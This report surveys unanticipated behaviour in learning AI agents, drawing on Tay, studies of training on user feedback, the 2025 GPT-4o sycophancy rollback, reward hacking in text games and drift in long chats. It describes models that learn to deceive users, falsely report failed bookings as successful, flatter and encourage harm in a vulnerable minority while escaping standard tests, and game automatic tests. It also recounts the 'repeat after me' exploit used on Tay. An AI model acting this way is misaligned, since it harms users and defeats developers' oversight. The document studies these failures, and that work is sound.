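# Unanticipated behaviour in AI agents that learn, and ethically questionable encounters with users

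## What is a learning agent, and when is its behaviour unanticipated?

A learning agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions or replies and whose behaviour changes as a result of its interactions. Chatbots can fit this description, as can video game characters, assistants that carry out tasks with software tools, and companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations. Developers can examine only a sample of such a system's behaviour before the public can use it, partly because some of the behaviour depends on what users will later do. The first person to see a new behaviour may therefore be a user. Often the consequences are minor, but sometimes the result is an ethically questionable encounter, an interaction in which the system exposes a person to morally troubling content, treatment or choices.

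In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) defined "learning software" as any software that "changes its program in response to its interactions". They were writing after the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. They contrasted learning software with ordinary software, whose code stays the same after release, so that when something goes wrong, people who know the code can connect the error to it. With learning software, they argued, it is unlikely that anyone has that knowledge, because the system keeps altering itself and because neural networks, the usual way of building it, are opaque even to their developers. The definition still works, but it needs care when applied to the systems of 2026, because most of them stop changing internally at release yet seem to their users to learn.

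### Agents, models and training

"Agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic's description depends on whether a language model directs its own steps and tool use. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, offer a plain, workable definition of an agent as anything that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. One of their examples is a program that browses online shops, compares prices and completes the purchase. A chatbot's environment is more limited and consists mostly of the person typing.

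*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines autonomy roughly as the ability to choose and carry out a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance. Autonomy comes in degrees and is separate from skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision. A developer can have the same model, with the same tools, either ask permission before every purchase or buy first and report afterwards. Users do not always know how much autonomy their agent has. In a study that Lassiter and Bent describe, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

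An agent does not have to learn. The best-known older definition, from Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) and reprinted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), requires autonomy, social ability, reactivity and initiative, but not learning. A game opponent that follows fixed rules can therefore be an agent, while a spam filter can learn without being much of an agent. This report is about systems that are agents and also learn.

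A modern chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the output improves on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, a score that training is designed to increase, such as a user's rating or success at a task.

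Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an unusually clear worked example. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor in which a model suggests what the programmer will do next. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25 and is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25. Training that raises the average reward will therefore tend to produce a model that suggests above the threshold and shows nothing below it. The developers never wrote a rule to that effect. They chose three numbers, and the behaviour followed. (The real reward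 is more complicated, as Jain and colleagues say.)

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account when it writes its next reply. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or results from tools.

### Five places where learning can happen

An app might, for example, have a companion character called Bram, a retired ship's cook who tells stories and asks about the user's day. Bram is invented, but each way the character's behaviour could change exists in some real system.

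Training in simulated tasks comes before release. Developers have the model act many times in an artificial setting and reward the behaviour they like. For Bram, the setting would be thousands of conversations with simulated users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that this is the main way developers train coding agents such as Cursor's Composer, and that it has worked very well for code. They add that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. This difficulty probably matters more for a companion chatbot than for a coding agent, because the user is nearly the chatbot's whole environment.

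In retraining between releases, the company collects users' reactions, trains a new version on them, tests it and replaces the old version with it. Ratings that users give Bram in spring therefore affect how Bram behaves in summer. OpenAI's 2026 help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has the relevant setting on, and that by default it does not train on content from business and education workspaces.

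Online learning removes the wait by updating the model itself from live interactions while it is in use. If users on Tuesday responded warmly to coarse jokes, Bram would tell more of them to everybody on Wednesday. In *Project Thyia*, Gaina, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2019) proposed a similar agent that would play games without end, learn from each one, stream its play and take suggestions from viewers.

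Among commercial systems, Cursor comes closest to online learning. Jain and colleagues reported that rolling out a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of its suggestion model and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. They called the approach unusual, since most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' work and release a new model every few months. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues were shipping new checkpoints of Composer, a full agent, as often as every five hours. Whether to call this online learning or very fast retraining is partly a matter of taste. Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before deploying it, and programmers work with finished checkpoints. Still, someone working a long day may use two different models, the later one shaped by other people's reactions that morning.

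The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes large general-purpose models as frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed while people talk to them. Frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale. One technical reason is that new training tends to overwrite what a model already knew, so suddenly and completely that researchers call it "catastrophic forgetting". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the problem is as hard to fix in current language models as in the toy models where researchers first saw it more than 35 years ago.

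Laboratories are working on ways around this. In October 2026 Google researchers described a method in which a model regularly stops taking input while a training process writes new information from recent use into its lasting weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method is published research and not yet part of a product. A November 2026 preprint describes a further step, in which a model edits its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model's best result was a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on a set of maths problems. The gains did not build up, because each session began again from the original weights, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

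A chatbot can change within one conversation without any training, because every message enters the context window and affects later replies. If a user spends an hour joking with Bram about drowning, the next story will probably include a drowning. Every chatbot that uses earlier messages changes in this way, and the change ends with the conversation unless something carries it over.

A system with persistent memory stores notes or records from one session and places them in the context window of a later one. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that these notes work in the same way as the summaries a model writes when its context window fills up and it has to continue from a shorter version. Such memory is now common. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations in April 2025. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, saves notes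 by topic during the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that the feature is on by default for individual plans, and that the chat product shares its memory with Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud.

Anthropic tells users that they can see everything Claude has stored about them, topic by topic, while OpenAI says its summary may omit details that still influence a reply. At both companies, deleting a conversation does not by itself delete every memory that came from it.

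### What "it learns from you" usually means

When a company's page says its chatbot "builds understanding over time", as Anthropic's does, it means that the chatbot stores notes. The underlying model is the same for everyone. Does such a system change its program, as Miller and colleagues' definition requires?

On a narrow reading, where the program is only the weights, most chatbots of 2026 are not learning software while people use them. *Continual Learning in Token Space*, which summarises the position of Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, also counts the instructions, retrieved documents and conversation history as part of the "effective program". On this view, two copies of one model with different contexts can behave like entirely different agents. Such agents are harder to anticipate than a word processor that keeps a preferred font, though one might object that the broader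 definition makes almost everything learning software, including the word processor. The word processor's developer wrote down the list of fonts, but nobody has a list of the ways in which six months of notes about a user's divorce could alter what Bram says.

The broad reading is better for asking what a user may encounter, because the user sees the system's behaviour and never its weights. The narrow reading matters when a developer needs to fix a problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a developer can delete a harmful document that the system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

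Frozen language models further complicate the contrast that Miller and colleagues drew in 2017. The ordinary software in that contrast was fixed at release, and somebody understood it. A frozen model is also fixed at release, but its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody understands it in that sense, and it can surprise its makers without learning anything new.

### Four senses of "unanticipated"

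Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour that the developers neither tested for nor expected when they released the system. People often use "unanticipated" more loosely and tend to mix up four different situations.

Behaviour may be unanticipated simply because the developers did not test for it. Bram's developers knew that some users would talk for many hours at a stretch, but they did not take the time to run a test conversation longer than forty minutes. In the sixth hour of one real conversation, Bram's replies became abusive.

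The behaviour may be unforeseen. For example, a woman asks Bram, a ship's cook character, to talk like her late father, who was also a ship's cook. Bram then speaks as the father and blames her for his death. Nobody on the team had considered that users would ask the character to imitate someone who had died, though somebody could have.

Or the behaviour may be unforeseeable in detail. After four months of stored notes, Bram now scolds a man recovering from an eating disorder whenever he mentions a missed meal. Before release, the team could not have predicted this exact combination of a cook, these notes and this user, but it could have predicted that some harmful combination would turn up. Miller and colleagues make this point about Tay when they write that its developers may not have anticipated the particular risk, but should have anticipated that Tay might behave in ways they did not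 anticipate.

Finally, developers may have known about the behaviour and judged it rare. In one test conversation out of 50,000, Bram threatened to reveal a user's secrets if she logged off. The team could not get rid of the behaviour and released the app anyway. If that failure rate (the probability that one conversation contains the unwanted behaviour) holds in use, an app with a million conversations a day will produce about twenty such threats each day. The users who receive them will be surprised, but the company knew this could happen, so strictly speaking the behaviour is not unanticipated.

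It is often hard to tell these apart from outside. Miller and colleagues could not establish whether Tay's weakness was apparent to Microsoft before the release or only afterwards. Where the learning happens also affects what a test could have found. If Bram scolds because of stored notes, a tester who put the same notes into the context window before release might have seen the scolding, because the weights that produce it were already in place. If online learning had changed the weights, the behaviour would not have existed before release for a tester to find.

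### Target, witness, participant

Encounters differ in the person's role. A person is the target when the system directs its behaviour at them, as with the woman Bram threatens or a user whom a companion chatbot manipulates into staying online. Gabriel and colleagues name manipulation and emotional harm as dangers of intimate relationships with AI agents.

A witness sees or hears something disturbing that the system does not aim at them. For example, a user asks Bram for a sea story and gets a detailed account of a cabin boy being tortured. There may be one witness or many. Miller and colleagues compare Tay and Candid in this way. Large parts of the public could read Tay's posts. Candid was a social media service whose learning software scored people's posts and held some of them back, so any harm fell only on the person whose post it had judged.

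A participant is a user who is drawn into a troubling act or choice. Bram stops the story and asks the user which of two shipmates to throw overboard, or offers to help him word a cruel message to his sister, which he sends. Games often put users in this position because a player has to act for anything to happen. Gaina and colleagues worried that people would send their game-playing agent games about killing a particular race, or suggest unethical strategies to it. A viewer who votes for such a strategy has taken part, unlike one who only watches.

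Agents that use tools can involve someone in a wrong without giving them a choice. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. Only the in-house team should see the brief, but the assistant also sends it to people outside the team. The lawyer is now party to a breach of privacy that she did not intend, even though the assistant was acting on her instructions.

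## How does training by interaction produce behaviour nobody designed?

Unwanted behaviour can arise in the same way as Cursor's unwritten rule about when to show a suggestion. A developer trains the agent on a signal, such as what users type, how they rate its replies, or whether it finishes its task, and that signal turns out to favour behaviour the developer did not have in mind. This can happen without anyone intending harm, although in the best-known case some users did intend it.

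### Learning from what users type

The simplest way for a chatbot to learn from people is to pick up their words. Microsoft's Tay, which went live on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the usual example. The company built it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the manner of a 19-year-old. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular users.

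According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), before releasing Tay the company built in a lot of filtering, ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the chatbot under a variety of conditions. It also had a reassuring precedent in XiaoIce, an earlier chatbot that some 40 million people in China were using. Some of the filtering was visible to users, since Tay gave safe, prepared answers when they brought up certain subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

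Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft began deleting them, and took Tay offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts. A week later the company accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, posting several times a second to its roughly 200,000 followers that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it offline again and later released a different chatbot, Zo.

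In its apology, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this attack, and it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. It added that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes.

Many of Tay's worst posts came from users who told it to "repeat after me", which made it post whatever they typed next. If Tay only copied a sentence on command, nothing in it had to change. The mistake in that case was to let strangers publish under the chatbot's name, and a tester could have found it in a minute by typing something vile after the command. Tay would have learned from users only if what some of them typed changed what it later wrote to others.

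Some posts fit that description better. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" without being told to repeat it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay progressing from parroting users to holding offensive conversations of its own. But the Holocaust reply may have come from the public text on which Microsoft had trained Tay before release, not from the attackers. Microsoft did not explain in its apology which vulnerability the attackers had used, and outsiders do not know whether the repeat function was built in or something Tay had picked up. Tay is therefore a weaker example of learning than its reputation suggests.

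SimSimi, a South Korean chat app from 2002, is a clearer example. Its users taught it replies directly, and it then gave those replies to other people. If someone taught it an insult as the answer to "how are you?", a stranger who asked that question could receive the insult. Boyfriend Maker was a dating game for phones in which the player chatted with a simulated boyfriend. Apple removed it from the App Store in 2012 because the boyfriend's messages included violent and sexual content.

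When a system learns from text, its bad behaviour usually resembles something a person once typed, so the developer can search that text for the source. Ratings are harder to police, because users can teach the system a bad reply that none of them wrote, just by approving of it.

### Learning from clicks and ratings

An agent that earns its reward from users' reactions can earn more by influencing the users. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, derived this from the standard model of a decision-maker. The agent is in a state *s* and considers an action *a*. For each state *s′* that might follow, it multiplies the probability of that state by its utility *U* (here, the reward), and it adds up the results:

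EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the agent is a recommender system, a program that chooses which videos or articles to show, and its reward is a click. The next state depends largely on what the user does, so an action scores well if it makes a click more likely. The formula has no term for whether the click benefits the user.

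Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways of influencing the user. Suppose Bram, the invented ship's cook, earns a reward whenever a user comes back the next day. Bram could tell better stories, which is trading because both sides benefit. It could break off each story at the most exciting point, which is a nudge because it exploits a human weakness without saying anything false. It could claim that it will forget the user if she stays away, which is deception. Or it could withhold the recipes she has saved until she has chatted for ten minutes, which is coercion. All four increase the same reward, and the agent observes only that the user returned, so it cannot tell whether it has satisfied a wish or exploited a weakness.

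Influence of this kind can be effective. Burr and colleagues cite experiments with 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to a person's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. The process may also reinforce itself. If a user clicks on slightly extreme articles, receives more of them and shifts her opinions, her next clicks will reward the system for showing her more extreme articles. Burr and colleagues were cautious about the long-term effects and considered the evidence on behavioural addiction inconclusive.

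They were also writing about systems that, as they remarked, people could not converse with. A chatbot composes its own text instead of picking from a catalogue as a recommender does, so it has far more ways to influence someone. Still, the argument only establishes an incentive. Training might never find the harmful ways of earning the reward, or honest service might earn more of it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on user feedback produces manipulation and deception. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the situations they tested. The model conversed with simulated users, whose reactions came from other language models. The researchers then trained it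 to give more replies like those that received a thumbs-up and fewer like those that received a thumbs-down, and repeated the cycle with the new version. They chose four situations in which they expected the ratings to be misleading.

| Situation | Why a bad reply could earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful wish, such as taking a drug | Encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on how to carry it out |
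| Booking a ticket | The user cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky act | The act feels good at first, and the rating comes soon afterwards | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Nobody had shown the model a manipulative reply to imitate. It produced varied replies at random, and training made the ones that scored well more likely. The same problems developed in another family of models, Google's Gemma 2, including its largest version, which has 27 billion weights.

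The researchers list several reasons why real people might give ratings like these. People enjoy validation, they rate a reply before its consequences appear, and they often cannot see what the system did on their behalf. Some may also reward bad behaviour on purpose, which would be similar to the attack on Tay but carried out through ratings.

In these first runs every user gave exploitable ratings. That is hardly realistic for therapy-style talk, since plenty of people would mark down a chatbot that told them to take drugs. A small minority can be enough, however, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 98% of users give an honest reply an average rating of 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the other 2% give honesty 0.2 and flattery 1.0. A model could follow any of these policies:

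| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty to everyone | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.690 |
| Flattery to everyone | 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1.0 | 0.608 |
| Flattery to the 2% only | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 1.0 | 0.706 |

If the model treats everyone alike, honesty scores higher, and flattery would overtake it only if more than about 11% of users preferred flattery. But if the model can identify those users, however few there are, it scores highest by flattering them and being honest with everyone else. It does not have to identify them very accurately. If it flattered all of the 2% who prefer flattery and, by mistake, one in ten of the other users, it would still average 0.696, which is better than honesty to everyone.

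Targeted flattery is also hard to detect. If a reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, the probability that none involves one of the 2% is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. Otherwise, the reviewer will typically find one to three flattering replies among nearly a hundred honest ones, and may well attribute them to chance.

Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in the therapy-style conversations. They gave 98% of the simulated users a background that suggested independence and 2% one that suggested gullibility or over-dependence on the chatbot. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. After training, the model gave harmful encouragement to the gullible users and behaved properly with everyone else. The result held even when the background did not describe those users as gullible, so the model could evidently use other cues.

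The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking situation, however, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

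Standard tests did not reliably reveal the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Scores often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Models trained on the extra safety examples scored better on the tests but still encouraged harmful wishes. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, though it may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

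All the users in this experiment were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers call the set-up for risky advice unrealistic. Real users might notice manipulation sooner or punish it more. Williams and colleagues answer that their conclusion holds if even a small share of real users give ratings of this kind, which seems a modest assumption. They also point out that a model generally has no information about the paid raters on whom companies have traditionally relied. It can therefore exploit only the weaknesses that raters have in common, whereas a user who describes her problems gives it a good deal of information about herself. The researchers do not estimate how often such manipulation would arise in a commercial model trained on many rewards at once.

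### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial but less clear-cut case followed on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for answers that are, among other things, correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The balance between these rewards shapes the final behaviour. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

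OpenAI then tested the update, and results on prepared test sets generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

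The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of ratings had helped train the update. If flattery earns a thumbs-up during training, it will probably earn one during the test too, so a good result could not rule out flattery.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions in the model's context window, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before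 each launch and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block one.

Ratings were probably one of several causes. OpenAI had made a number of changes at once and did not publish an experiment that separates their effects. It said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In some cases, stored memories made the flattery worse. The update is therefore consistent with the results of Williams and colleagues but does not confirm them. It was also easier to catch than the behaviour in their experiment. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic in general, so the company found out within two days. A version that flattered only a vulnerable 2% of users might have passed the same checks and stayed in use for much longer.

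### Learning from success at a task

A developer can avoid the weaknesses of ratings by rewarding success at a task, since flattery does not help an agent win a game or repair a program. But the score measures only what the developer chose to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way that its developers did not want. Suppose that a coding agent earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. The agent could earn the same reward by writing a correct program or by writing one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

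Games provided an early way to study the moral side of this. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom, a game company of the 1980s, in which the player types short commands and reads what happens. Students went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled the morally significant events with a severity from 1 to 3. Theft, for example, has a severity of 2 and murder 3. The researchers could then compare the points a game awards with the morality of what the player did.

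The points awarded for an action often did not match its morality. In one scene, the player earns points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In others, helping an old man earns no points, and blowing pepper into a butler's face carries no penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues also examined walkthroughs, lists of commands that experts had written to reach the maximum score quickly. In these, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Since the walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions, players often seem to have to do something wrong to win.

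The agents of 2021 were too weak to show what behaviour such a reward eventually produces. The best of them, which learned from the game's score, made less than 4% of the possible progress on average. The researchers added up the severity of the harm that each agent did to others in an episode. The total was 3.13 for this agent and 2.75 for one that chose more or less at random from similar commands, so learning from the score had not made it much more harmful than choosing at random. The expert walkthroughs, which finished the games, had a total of 14.12, and an agent good enough to win would presumably have come closer to that.

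Hendrycks and colleagues then gave the agent an "artificial conscience". A separate language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, scored each possible command for immorality. If the score was above a threshold, the system subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value, which in effect ruled it out. The total fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, while progress in the games hardly changed. (The paper also mentions a reduction of 64%, which does not match its own averages.) When the researchers used their own moral labels instead of the language model's scores, the total dropped to 0.13, again with little change in progress. Most of the harm had thus been unnecessary, at least in the parts of the games these agents reached, and they had done it because the game score did not penalise it.

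Current language models are far more capable than those game players, and this may change the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, because large models act in open-ended settings and can reason about how their developers evaluate them. A weak agent has to find loopholes by trial and error, but a model that can work out how a grader operates could find them more directly, including ones the developers have never noticed.

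### When training for one thing changes another

Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour consistently spread from one topic to others within the same situation, and often to different situations as well. If Bram learns to flatter people about their cooking, the character may also become less honest about their health. Because the behaviour spread, the researchers expected standard tests to detect it, but the tests often did not. The behaviour apparently did not spread to everything, and its limits were hard to predict from outside.

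Side effects of this kind do not require user feedback. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including an earlier version of GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They used no user ratings, only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The examples were 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendlier style under instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewrites against the originals.

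The warmer models made more mistakes anyway. Their probability of giving a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

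To check whether any additional training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on a test of broad knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen little sign of a problem.

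One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues consider is that the connection already exists in human conversation. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other, so a model that has learned from their text may pick up both habits together. The researchers have not shown that this is the mechanism. They relate their result to other findings about narrow training, in which models trained on insecure code or bad advice went on to recommend illegal acts or express disturbing views.

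The size of the effect in a commercial product is also uncertain. Companies may use more elaborate training, and messages that combine a personal disclosure, strong emotion and a factual question may be rare. But the researchers used ordinary conversations, and a companion chatbot might learn from more intimate ones. They also found that instructing a model to be warm, without any training, produces a weaker and less consistent version of the effect. Bram's developers might therefore make the character a less reliable source of medical advice just by describing it as kind in its instructions.

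## How can an agent change after release without being retrained?

An agent with fixed weights can behave differently after release because the text in its context window keeps changing. The description of its character is only part of that text. Drift is a gradual change in behaviour of this kind, over one long conversation or a period of use.

### Fixed weights, changing text

To write a reply, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given its context. The software picks one, adds it to the context, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If *M* is the model, *C* the context, *r* the reply and *u* the user's next message, then one turn of conversation looks like this:

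*r* ~ *M*(*C*), and then *C*′ = *C* + *r* + *u*

The symbol ~ means that the reply is partly random. *M* is the same at every turn, but *C* grows, partly because the model's own replies are added to it. Suppose Bram happens to swear in his fifth reply. From then on, the context contains a conversation in which the cook swears, and a model that learned from human writing will tend to continue the same way. If the user swears back, the tendency gets stronger. Another user who starts with the same Bram but gets a different fifth reply may find that he stays polite all evening.

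Besides the text of its conversations, an agent may have notes from earlier sessions, small programs that it wrote and saved as tools, and messages from other agents. Some agents can also rewrite their own instructions. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agents of Chaos*. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, operating instructions and user profile in text files and loads them into the context on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, so a remark in one chat can become a standing instruction in later ones.

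### Long conversations

Microsoft had this problem with the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Little more than a week later, Prakash (2023) reported that the chatbot was answering some users with what looked like anger, fear and confusion. It told one user, who had identified themselves as a journalist, that it felt "betrayed and angry". Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to it for two hours and, according to GeekWire, wrote that the encounter unsettled him so deeply that he could not sleep afterwards.

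Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully envisioned. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not match its designed tone. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* gives the company's two explanations. A long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied users' tone. Copying can reinforce itself, since a hostile message produces a hostile reply, both stay in the context, and the user may well respond with more hostility.

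OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported that on 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and said it intended to go higher. The remedy fits the company's explanation, because clearing the context does not change the weights. But a short session also gives users less time to provoke a chatbot deliberately, and Microsoft did not publish a test that separated the two effects.

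Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used three models whose internal workings are open to researchers, Gemma 2 (27 billion weights), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They recorded each model's activations as it played 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. The result is a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could place any reply, from those resembling the helpful assistant that the developers trained to those resembling some other character.

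Next, the researchers had three other language models act as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the assistant's normal range when the simulated user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, none of which was trying to break the model's safety training.

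Lu and colleagues also tested how position on the axis relates to behaviour. They gave a model a role and a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone does not make a character dangerous, since "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

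Some conversations ended badly. One simulated user believed they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned their family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". Llama endorsed another user's wish to leave the world behind and missed the suicidal meaning. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while holding the activations within the normal range, the models answered more cautiously, which suggests that the internal shift helped cause the bad replies.

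Lu and colleagues found little sign that a model keeps drifting once it has started. The position of each reply depended mostly on what the user had just written. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, Qwen was playing an insider-trading broker and consistently answered unethical questions. After a series of practical how-to questions, it returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

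This makes drift easier to reverse than the word suggests, but only if the user changes the subject. Someone in distress who receives a more intimate reply will probably send a more intimate message next, which makes the model drift further. The experiment used simulated users, so it could not show how strongly real people do this. It also did not test any of the most capable models of its time.

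### Notes that outlast the conversation

Starting a new conversation removes the old text, but persistent memory brings some of it back. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of notes about the user into each new conversation. The notes are short, and leaving something out of them can matter as much as including it.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested how memory affects sycophancy. It used generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and measured how far models sided with the user over the correct answer. Across five models and three memory systems, sycophancy was higher with a memory system than with the raw chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. One plausible reason is that a note about the user may preserve the user's mistake but omit the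 chatbot's correction, which the full transcript includes.

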